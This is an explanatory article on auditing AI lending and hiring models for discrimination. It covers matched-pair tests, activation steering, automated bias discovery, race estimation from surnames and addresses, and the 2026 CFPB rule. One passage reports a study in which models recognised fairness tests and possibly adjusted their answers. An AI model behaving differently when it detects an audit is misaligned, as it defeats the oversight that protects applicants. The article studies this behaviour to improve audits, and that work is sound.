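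The more common objection is the loss of accuracy. One practitioner complained of modelers who argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Some companies accept no loss at all because, they say, it would reduce their profits. Another practitioner pointed out that lenders often let a model's performance drop by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination. A change that narrows the gap for one group can also widen it for another, and lenders have to consider many groups at once.

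Searching is harder for people outside the lender. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the straightforward methods require access to the model or to much of its training data. For generated profiles, an outsider would also need the prompt and the language model that writes the profiles. Fagan's proposal to leave the search mainly to the people suing the bank depends on their getting this access.

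Whether an alternative counts as equally good can depend on how the lender measures performance. Li and colleagues tried eight ways of adding examples to GPT-4o-mini's prompt, which reduced the gap by sex from 0.194 to between 0.017 and 0.103. Accuracy fell from 78% to between 63% and 71%, so a lender that would accept a drop of at most two percentage points would have rejected all eight. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because about 78% of the customers in this dataset did not default. All eight versions beat the original prompt on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to defaulters and everyone else. The conventional models had higher accuracy, higher macro-F1 and a smaller gap by sex than GPT-4o-mini with any of the nine prompts, so a lender's search should also include models of this kind.

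## Tests with matched pairs and tests inside the model

In a matched-pair test, an auditor changes one detail of an application and runs the decision again. The test requires no repayment data or records of real customers' race or sex, because the auditor chooses what each application signals.

### From résumés to language models

The best-known matched-pair test comes from hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés white-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with one for every 15 with Black-sounding names.

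The researchers wrote everything the employers saw, so the gap couldn't come from details missing from the researchers' data, as it can with real applicants. Some earlier studies sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but two actors are never quite alike, and the actors knew what the study was about.

The experiment measured the effect of names, which can suggest social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for an effect of class using birth records that gave the education of the mothers who had chosen each name. They found little relationship between the mothers' education and callbacks.

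An employer would notice two copies of one résumé. A language model has no memory of an earlier request unless someone includes it, so an auditor can submit the same application twice and change only the name. Most pairs get the same answer both times. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the version with the white-sounding name succeeds, and c the number in which only the other version does. If the name makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test checks whether they are too far apart for chance:

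χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If names had no effect, a value above 3.84 would arise less than 5% of the time.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in acceptance rates (McNemar χ² ≈ 186). None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points. A lender that replaces its language model has to repeat the test, because even the direction of the gap can change.

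### Swap the name in the text or in the row?

With generated profiles, an auditor can swap the name in the finished text, or swap it in the customer's row and have the model write the profile again. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers and gives the writing model their first names. As in the earlier example, the model describes people with women's names as "careful with money" 70% of the time and people with men's names 30% of the time. It describes everyone else as "financially disciplined". A loan model then reads the profiles but doesn't use the names. It would approve 600 of the customers and reject 200 with either phrase. The remaining 200 get a loan only if their profiles contain "financially disciplined".

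An auditor who changes "Laura" to "Mark" in the finished profiles will find no effect, because the loan model ignores names. But the name already affected the wording when the language model wrote the profile, and changing the name afterward leaves that wording the same.

If the auditor changes the name in the row and generates new profiles, these are the results to expect:

| Test | Approved only as Mark | Approved only as Laura | Approval rate as Mark | Approval rate as Laura |
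|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name swapped in Laura's finished profile | 0 | 0 | 66% | 66% |
| Name swapped in the row, profile written again | 98 | 18 | 74% | 66% |

The first design is still useful because it tests the loan model by itself. If a gap appears only when the language model rewrites the profiles, the auditor knows that the wording causes it. Swapping "careful with money" for "financially disciplined" in the finished text would then confirm which phrase matters. Leininger and colleagues used the second design for their German résumés, but their test did not include a hiring decision.

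Names are convenient to swap because they should have no bearing on repayment. Other clues are harder to test because they may be relevant to it. If the auditor removes two closed joint accounts from a row and the decision changes, the loan model may have reacted to a likely divorce or to a real change in the customer's finances.

### Random changes and obvious tests

In the second design, 116 of the 1,000 decisions differ between Laura and Mark. If the auditor kept the name Laura and had the model write every profile twice, about 84 decisions would still differ, because the model doesn't always choose the same phrase. About 42 customers would be approved only the first time and about 42 only the second. The 116 differences between Laura and Mark split 98 to 18 instead, which is evidence that the name has an effect. The total of 116 is hard to interpret until the auditor has measured how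 many decisions change when the name stays the same.

Real models also change their answers when the request stays the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment in which six medical models reversed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions on a second run. In their own audit, Young and Matthews gave medical cases to 17 models in 24 configurations and varied the patient's race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. The model and its settings mattered much more. Across configurations, the same type of patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, so a lender should test the exact configuration it uses.

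A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models invented job applications, consumer credit files and emergency cases that differed only in the person's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. When they put one application under four names and asked for a ranking, the models always returned a tie. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the four applications also differed in quality, the share fell to 2%.

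The ties could mean that the models detected a test and adjusted their answers. But the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may simply reflect the matching contents. Either way, comparing otherwise identical applications side by side reveals little about how a model treats real ones. Candidates listed first also ranked slightly higher in the disguised tests. Sending each version in a separate request avoids this order effect and probably makes the test less obvious.

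### Equal approvals for 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications

In the mortgage experiment from the first section, published in May 2026, Tripathy and Buckmann tested a model with matched pairs and examined its internal workings. Both work at the Bank of England but do not speak for it. Each application gave a name, credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, had to answer with one letter for approval or another for denial.

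The model approved 409 applications with white-associated names and 407 with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs got different answers, 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name. McNemar's test statistic was 0.05, far below the threshold for significance. By the usual calculation, a true gap of more than one percentage point is unlikely, at least with these names and this prompt. The approval rate rose with the credit score, so the model was using information in the applications.

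Tripathy and Buckmann then looked inside the model, Gemma 3 12B, which processes text in 48 layers. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word, and the next layer uses them. The researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, and subtracted those for the white-named version from those for the Black-named version. They then averaged the differences over all the pairs, which tends to cancel out the peculiarities of individual names and leave what the Black-named applications had in common.

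This average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and then suppressing it before answering. But the difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations both in layer 24, where it started to grow, and in layer 46, where it peaked. Part of the growth may therefore be due to activations getting larger overall in later layers.

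### Activation steering

Activation steering tests whether such a difference can affect a model's answers. The researcher changes the activations while the model is working and checks whether the answer changes:

new activations = old activations + α × average difference

The number α sets the strength of the change. At α = 1, the change is about as large as the average effect of replacing a white name with a Black one. Tripathy and Buckmann tried values of α from 5 to 40.

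They used 100 pairs for this test, and the model had approved 32 of the applications with white names. At α = 40, adding the difference in the middle layers, from about 18 to 24, turned almost all of these approvals into denials. Adding it in early or late layers had little effect. When the researchers instead subtracted the difference from denied applications with Black names, few of the denials became approvals.

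The difference might have no effect in the late layers because it is only noise by then. To check, the researchers added the difference from layer 46 in layer 24. This reversed all 32 approvals at α = 10, which suggests that the late difference still contained information that could affect decisions. However, the layer 46 difference was also much larger than layer 24's own, so it needed a smaller α to produce the same push.

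The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller and reversed far fewer decisions, which is some evidence that the original difference was related to race. The evidence would be stronger if they had scaled both differences to the same size, because a smaller difference multiplied by the same α makes a smaller change.

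The pattern varied between models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names and in later layers. Steering Llama 3.1 8B in its sensitive layers made its answers incoherent.

### Does a suppressed signal matter?

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing a model's outputs is not enough. They propose that regulators could require suppliers to show that adding such differences to a model's activations doesn't systematically change its decisions. They also report that people who deliberately tried to make the model discriminate by name succeeded. The equal approval rates therefore depended on the prompt and model version tested, both of which lenders change.

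One objection to the steering result is that no real applicant causes a difference 40 times the normal size. When the difference was its normal size, 22 of 1,500 decisions changed, split almost evenly. A large enough push based on something harmless, such as the applicant's county, might also change decisions, but the experiment didn't test this. An auditor who treated the steering result as discrimination couldn't name anyone who had been denied a loan because of it.

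The reply is convincing about whether the tested system discriminates. The steering result is better seen as a warning that equal treatment could be fragile. A lender can respond without looking inside the model, by repeating the matched-pair test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the format of the applications. Many lenders would have no other choice, because suppliers of closed models don't provide the access to internal numbers that steering requires. Steering also wouldn't show a lender what to fix, because Tripathy and Buckmann searched for individual features inside the model that corresponded to race and found none.

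An output audit can also fail simply because it varies the wrong thing. Gemma 3 12B passed this test on names, but other researchers found that its loan decisions changed with the applicant's English.

### Letting a language model choose what to vary

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the matched-pair test. They wanted to find features that influence a model's decisions but that the model doesn't mention when it explains its reasoning. For loans, they used 2,500 invented applications written in ordinary language, and proceeded as follows:

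1. They sorted the applications into 10 groups of similar ones, took three from each, and asked a language model which features might influence a biased reader.
2. For each feature, another model wrote two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without it or with its opposite. A further model checked whether the versions differed in other ways as well. Across the study, this check eliminated 42% of the proposed features.
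3. The model under test reasoned in writing about each version, then approved or rejected it.
4. The researchers applied McNemar's test to the decisions. They dropped any feature that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision had changed.

Testing many features creates a risk of false alarms. If 100 features have no effect, about five will still look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% by the number of features they tested, typically 30 to 190 per model, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below about 5% for each model. They started with 200 applications and doubled the number at each stage. They stopped testing a feature early only if the evidence was very strong or the feature had almost no chance of becoming significant, which cut the cost by about a third.

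The table shows which unmentioned features affected loan decisions in the seven models, and by how much.

| Applicants the models favored | Models | Difference in approval rate | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| People who wrote fluent English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 points | 3.5 points |
| People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 points | 3.3 points |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 points | Not flagged |
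| Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 points | Not flagged |

In one example, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income suspiciously high for a janitor and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved him. The difference in a single pair could be chance, since the researchers ran each version only once and the model's answers were partly random. The evidence for the effect is the imbalance over 1,490 pairs.

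The result for English is the most relevant to proxies because mistakes in English can indicate a person's national origin. An auditor who swapped only names would not have found this result.

Of the 52 effects the researchers reported across loans, hiring and university admissions, 17 had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because the formula is designed for two separate samples and ignores the pairing. The researchers also repeated the loan test on Gemma 3 12B five times. The test flagged the advantage for women every time, the advantages for fluent English and formal writing four times, and an advantage for ethnic minorities twice, and no run contradicted another. In a separate check, the procedure found 85% of the hidden biases that the researchers had planted.

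A lender would have to change the fourth step. Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for undisclosed influences on a model's decisions, so they dropped any that its output cited. A fair lending audit should keep and test those too, because an applicant rejected for their religion is no better off when the output gives religion as the reason.

Generated profiles would also change what the test can find. If a model writes the profile from a row of data, the applicant's own English never reaches the loan model, and the writing model determines how formal the profile is. If it wrote more formally about some groups than others, a loan model like Gemma 3 12B might favor those groups.

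### Clues that survive anonymization

Hobbies and volunteer work can signal a person's background even without a name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested this with 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with men or women from four ethnic groups.

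The 18 models they tested could infer both gender and ethnicity very accurately. For ethnicity, the listed languages were enough. Gender became clear only as the clues accumulated, much as it did with the three phrases that each passed the proxy test:

| What the résumé included | Gender score (F1) for Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
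| All of these and hobbies | 0.98 |

Tan and colleagues then had the models compare each version with a résumé that lacked the added section. A win counted as 1 and a tie as a half. For jobs that neither men nor women dominate, the average score was 0.65 for versions with Chinese markers, 0.61 for Caucasian, 0.59 for Malay and 0.58 for Indian. Every group scored above 0.5, so adding the section seems to have helped in every version, but more in some than in others.

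Membership in a robotics club might indicate a useful skill, so these gaps aren't necessarily due to ethnicity. The researchers therefore tested four models on versions that differed only in the languages listed. The version with Chinese languages did best in all four. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.01 to 0.13, and GPT-5 mini had the largest. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer there could have an ordinary business reason to value Mandarin.

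*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) removed this difficulty by using only résumés in English. The résumés were for professional jobs in Sydney and differed only in a section on community activities and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 69% when the clues were subtle.

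The models made little use of what they could infer. When they scored the résumés out of 100, the average difference between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points. But most of the models shortlisted every candidate, so the shortlisting test could hardly have revealed a gap.

Chen and Xiao also show how an auditor can create a gap by accident. When they made the models choose between two résumés without allowing ties, minority versions appeared to be selected only 0.39 times as often as Anglo ones, which would be an alarming adverse impact ratio. The gap disappeared when the models could declare a tie, which most of them did at least 94% of the time. Models that had to choose tended to pick whichever résumé came first.

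### Signals that nobody thought to vary

A matched-pair test can find the effect of a signal only if the test varies that signal. Swapping names doesn't show how a model responds to race in general, because different signals of the same race can have different effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signaled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement.

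On average, the three models tested usually gave Black and white users similar answers when names signaled race, but often gave them different answers when dialect or an explicit statement did. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favor Black users with some signals and white users with others. An auditor who had tried only names would have missed most of these differences.

For generated profiles, an auditor can vary the words that a leakage classifier relied on and add features that a language model proposes, but the list of features to test will never be complete. A model prompted to find details in 30 applications that might influence a biased person is unlikely to propose the choice between two German words for "specialist".

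Swapping a signal in the row and having the model write the profile again avoids part of this problem, because the auditor doesn't have to guess which words will change. But the auditor still has to choose which signal to swap. If a bank never gives its writing model the customers' names, swapping Laura for Mark will have no effect, even if the model describes customers who pay a dance school differently from those who pay a football club.

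## Auditing when nobody recorded race

An auditor can swap names on an application without knowing any real customer's race. Most other tests by group, including the adverse impact ratio and any leakage classifier trained on real profiles, require that information. US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for their race, but lenders that offer car loans, personal loans or credit cards generally aren't allowed to. Auditors therefore estimate each customer's race, usually from their surname and address, and run the tests on the estimates.

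### Why lenders don't ask

The ban dates from 1976 and also covers color, religion, national origin and sex, but not age. The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Regulation B (Equal Credit Opportunity)* (2003) explains that the ban exists because lenders who can't ask about race are less likely to consider it. Mortgages became an exception because regulators were particularly worried about discrimination in home lending and wanted data to monitor it.

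In 1999 the Federal Reserve proposed letting other lenders collect the data voluntarily. Most federal financial regulators, the Justice Department and consumer groups supported this, arguing that the data would help them enforce the law. Most of the industry opposed it, fearing that collection would soon become mandatory and that people would sue lenders using unreliable data. In 2003 the Federal Reserve's staff recommended keeping the ban, with an exception for lenders that test their own compliance. Regulation B still contains this exception. A lender that uses it must tell applicants that they don't have to answer and that the law forbids discriminating based on their answers.

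### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the online platform in Coots and colleagues' audit also used. It starts with the racial makeup of everyone in the country who has a given surname, then adjusts for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

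P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s a surname and g an area. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in the area. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities total 1.

Here is the calculation for an invented surname and area:

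| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Members of the group who live in the area, per million nationwide | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Product | 1.40 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| Probability | 30% | 65% | 4% |

The surname alone suggests that this person is white. The address makes it more likely that they are Black.

The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) checked BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race. The AUC was 0.95 for identifying Black applicants, 0.94 for Hispanic and 0.97 for Asian or Pacific Islander, but only 0.68 for American Indian or Alaska Native. The agency had dropped 12% of its original sample, almost always because the surname wasn't on the Census Bureau's list, which includes only names that at least 100 people share.

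BISG assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname says nothing about where they live:

P(g | r, s) = P(g | r)

The assumption that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group is often false. Relatives share surnames and tend to live near each other. The racial categories are also broad. Vietnamese and Indian Americans both count as Asian, but they have different surnames and often live in different places. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) reports that Greengard and Gelman have proposed a correction that uses state voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

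*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) cites evidence that BISG is most likely to misclassify members of racial minorities as white if they live in wealthy, educated neighborhoods. These are probably also the people lenders are most likely to approve.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for a loan, and the lender approves 80% of the white applicants and 60% of the Black applicants. The auditor estimates everyone's race and mislabels 200 people in each group. The gap in approval rates that the auditor finds depends on which people were mislabeled.

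| Labels | Approval rate, labeled white | Approval rate, labeled Black | Gap | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 |
| 20% wrong, at random | 76% | 64% | 12 points | 0.84 |
| 20% wrong, depending on neighborhood | 84% | 56% | 28 points | 0.67 |

If the errors are random, the people labeled Black are 800 Black applicants with a 60% approval rate and 200 white applicants with an 80% approval rate, so their combined rate is 64%. The same mixing lowers the rate for people labeled white to 76%. The true ratio of Black to white approval rates is 0.75, below the usual benchmark of 0.80, but the auditor measures 0.84, so the lender passes.

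In general, random errors shrink the gap as follows:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

Here e₁ is the share of people labeled white whose label is wrong, and e₂ is the same share for people labeled Black. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) shows that this happens within any one area even if the auditor knows every probability exactly and always picks the most likely group. The distortion is greater when one group is small. With 1,800 white and 200 Black applicants and the same 20% mislabeled in each group, most of the people labeled Black would be white, and the measured gap would be less than 6 points.

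In the last row, the labeling errors depend on where applicants live. The 200 Black applicants labeled white live in wealthier areas and have an 80% approval rate, compared with 55% for the other Black applicants. The 200 white applicants labeled Black live in poorer areas and have a 60% approval rate, compared with 85% for the other white applicants. The errors therefore raise the white group's measured approval rate and lower the Black group's, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

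Auditors can avoid some errors by using the probabilities directly, as the CFPB does, so that someone with a 65% chance of being Black counts as 65% of a Black applicant. If the CFPB had counted only people with a probability of at least 80%, it would have found 8,314 Hispanic applicants in its mortgage sample, when there were 11,073. But using probabilities doesn't solve the neighborhood problem. If Black applicants in wealthy areas get probabilities that are too low, the estimate still gives too little weight to the people with the highest approval rates.

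### Car insurance premiums in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues measured both effects in real data. They took about 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes from North Carolina's voter file, which records the race that voters report. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in that ZIP code. They then estimated each voter's race with BIFSG, a version of BISG that also uses first names, and chose the most likely group. This labeled nearly a third of the Black voters as white.

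When an auditor uses such labels in a regression, the estimate for each labeled group is a weighted average of the true effects for everyone in it. Only 74% of the voters labeled Black were Black, and most of the others were white. Of those labeled white, 11% were Black. The table shows how much more each group paid per month than white voters, by reported race and by estimated race. The middle column shows what the researchers would expect if this mixing were the only problem.

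| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mixing alone would have shrunk all three gaps, but only the gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters shrank. The gap for Black voters grew by 29%, probably because ZIP code affected both the labels and the premiums. BIFSG tends to assign people to the largest group in their area, and people in mostly Black areas faced higher premiums whatever their race. Even with controls for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimated gap for Black voters was 31% too high, while the other two were nearly right.

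The problem may be smaller for lenders than it was in the study. The study's premiums varied only with ZIP code, age and sex, whereas loan decisions also depend on a person's own finances, which BIFSG doesn't use.

But Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, also found errors in both directions in real loans. They compared how often each group borrowed from online lenders, using 267,212 pandemic loans to small businesses whose owners had reported their race. BIFSG overstated the gap between Hispanic and white borrowers by more than 40%, while another method understated it by about 30%. Three methods, including BISG, got the direction of the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers wrong. The methods that classified individuals most accurately didn't necessarily give the best estimates of the gaps.

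The same comparison included BIRDiE, a correction that McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race Is Not Observed*. BIRDiE assumes that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname makes no difference to the outcome. Its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true gaps between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers, but were less accurate for gaps involving Asian borrowers. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez suggest that Asian surnames reveal country of origin, which may itself affect where people borrow.

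### Bounds, and a dispute over car loans

Without stronger assumptions, an auditor can calculate only a range for the gap. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and an area, BISG gives each a 60% chance of being Black and a 40% chance of being white, and the lender approves 60 of them. Even if exactly 60 of the applicants are Black, the auditor doesn't know which ones. The lender may have approved all 60 Black applicants, or all 40 white applicants and only 20 Black applicants. The approval rate for Black applicants could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%. If 95 of the 100 applicants were Black, the rate would have to be between 58% and 63%.

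Kallus and colleagues, whose work Xin and colleagues discuss, showed how to calculate the narrowest range of possible gaps that the data allow. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but a range that includes zero can't establish that there is a gap.

Regulators have brought major cases that relied on estimated race. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory pricing of car loans. By 2016 regulators had also brought cases against Honda's and Toyota's finance companies and Fifth Third Bank. Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee called the method "junk science". The critics were right that BISG can overstate racial gaps. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which it did, one of them prepared for a lenders' trade association. They also cite a later study of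 loan approvals in which BISG understated the gaps. An auditor can't tell whether BISG is overstating or understating a gap without reported race for at least some of the borrowers.

### When the writing model has seen the surname

A leakage test on generated profiles may detect the customer's surname instead of race if the language model saw the surname when it wrote the profile and the auditor estimated the race label from the same surname.

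Suppose 1,000 customers live in one area, 500 with each of two surnames. Of the people with the first surname, 70% are Black and 30% are white. For the second surname, the shares are reversed. BISG therefore labels everyone with the first surname Black and everyone with the second white. One writing model always writes "careful with money" for the first surname and "financially disciplined" for the second. Another model chooses between the phrases according to the customer's actual race, which it works out from other details in the file.

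| What the wording depends on | AUC for the BISG label | AUC for actual race |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Actual race | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The audit ranks the two models in the wrong order. It reports perfect leakage for the model that reveals only a surname and much less leakage for the model that reveals every customer's race.

Corrections such as BIRDiE would not solve this, because they assume that surname makes no difference to the outcome once race and place are known. Here the outcome is the text, and the first model's wording depends entirely on the surname.

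A language model that writes customer profiles could easily infer race from a name. Dasanaike gave language models the names and counties of 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified voters' self-reported race 84% of the time, compared with 68% for BISG. For Black voters the figures were 82% and 49%, probably because the language model also used first and middle names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found the same advantage over BISG in Alabama and South Carolina, whose voter lists are never posted publicly, so the models weren't just relying on memorized lists.

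An auditor can reduce the problem by calculating the label from information the writing model wasn't given. If the model was given addresses but not names, the auditor could use surnames alone. In the CFPB's mortgage sample, using surnames alone lowered the AUC from 0.95 to 0.87 for Black applicants, but only from 0.94 to 0.93 for Hispanic applicants. More labels would be wrong, but mostly in ways unrelated to the text, so the test would tend to understate leakage. If the model was given names but not addresses, the auditor could use addresses alone. This is less safe, because the shops in a customer's record can reveal the neighborhood.

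### Labels guessed from the profile

An auditor with no names or addresses might ask a language model to guess each customer's race from the profile and use the guesses as labels. A leakage test with these labels would be circular, because it would measure only how well a classifier can reproduce the language model's guesses. Suppose the model guesses "Hispanic" whenever a profile mentions sending money abroad. A classifier trained on those guesses will learn the same rule, and its AUC will be close to 1 even if most of the customers who send money abroad are Filipino or Polish.

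Using such labels to compare approval rates would be no better, because the auditor would be comparing people who fit a stereotype with people who don't. With the guesses from Zaman and Garimella's study of chat histories as labels, an auditor checking for sex discrimination would count half of the women as men.

The guesses could also repeat the bias the auditor is looking for. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models with questions about 211 short biographies, changing only the person's name. The models' answers shifted in line with racial stereotypes.

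### Ways to get better labels

The most direct remedy is to ask customers their race, which lenders may do under the self-test exception. This avoids the surname problem, but answering is voluntary, and the people who answer may differ financially from those who don't. A lender also needs many answers. If 2,000 applicants responded and 200 of them were Black, the margin of error for a 20-point approval gap would be about 7 points either way. At a 20% response rate, the lender would have to ask 10,000 people to get those 2,000 answers. Even a small sample is useful for checking BISG, because the lender can see how many labels are wrong and whether the mislabeled people have unusual approval rates.

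Some lenders might prefer a trusted third party to hold the answers. Xin and colleagues point to UK government proposals for intermediaries that would test a company without showing it anyone's race. Someone would still have to collect the data and pay for the service. To test generated profiles, the intermediary would also need their text, and a paragraph about someone's spending is much harder to anonymize than an approval or a score.

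Auditors can match customers to public records to get their reported race without asking them. Six states record race at voter registration: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez note that researchers have already linked voter files to bank account records, but that cost, privacy law and limits on data use often prevent such linking. Voter files omit noncitizens and people who haven't registered, and people with very common names are harder to match. Better records exist, but few auditors can get them. The demographic data behind the Federal Reserve's study of credit scores aren't commercially available, according to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021).

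A cheaper kind of audit uses public data about places. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, studied about 500,000 credit scores from North Carolina using the racial makeup of each ZIP code's residents and of its mortgage applicants, since people who apply for credit may differ from their neighbors. This kind of audit can show that scores are lower in areas with more Black applicants, but not whether Black applicants in those areas have lower scores than white ones. In a 1980 case against the oil company Amoco, a court found that a chart of credit card approval rates by ZIP code in Atlanta wasn't enough even to require the company to justify its scoring.

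Synthetic names, as in the German résumé experiment, are the cheapest remedy and involve no private data. The labels are correct by design, but they describe the names rather than actual customers. Choosing the names is also difficult. Chasalow and colleagues had a language model list Asian surnames, and the list included Lee, although most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by using only the most distinctive names, but the test may then show a larger effect than the bank's real customers would experience.

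## What lenders are required to test

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, doesn't require lenders to check their decisions for gaps between groups. According to the CFPB's commentary, it does require a lender whose scoring system uses age to revalidate the system often enough to be sure that it still predicts risk. Lenders have tested for discrimination largely because they could be liable for it even when it was unintentional. By August 2026 the main federal agencies had stopped enforcing that kind of liability, so the tests a lender needs now depend on the type of loan, the state and how the lender uses a customer's profile.

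### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B recognized claims of disparate impact under the name "effects test". The idea came from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma without showing that the jobs needed one. The old official wording appears in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical summary by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. A claim had three steps:

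1. The claimant shows that a neutral practice has a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that another practice would reasonably meet the need as well, with less effect on the group.

In the earlier example, the lender that searched for better ways of writing profiles had an adverse impact ratio of 0.78 with its free descriptions. A claimant would start by citing that ratio, and the lender would reply that the profiles help it predict default. The claimant would then point to the fixed template, which predicted default slightly better and had a ratio of 0.81. If that difference was more than chance, the claimant should win without having to prove which phrase caused the gap or that anyone intended it.

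### The CFPB's 2026 rule

In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on April 22, 2026. The rule took effect on July 21.

Regulation B now provides that the effects test does not apply. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, the regulation still covers neutral criteria that someone "designed or applied" intending them as proxies.

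The word "applied" means a lender can be liable for a proxy it didn't create. Suppose a model trained for accuracy starts to rely on the phrase "careful with money", and an audit shows the lender that the phrase mostly describes women. The lender is liable if it keeps the phrase in order to reject women, but probably not if it keeps the phrase because it predicts default. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will harm women is not the same as intending that harm.

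The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The old ban covered statements that would discourage a reasonable person on a prohibited basis, and the commentary extended it to acts and practices. NCLC says these included targeted advertising. The new ban covers only statements that the lender knows or should know would make a reasonable person expect a refusal, or worse terms, because of a protected characteristic.

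The remaining change bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

### Does the Act cover effects?

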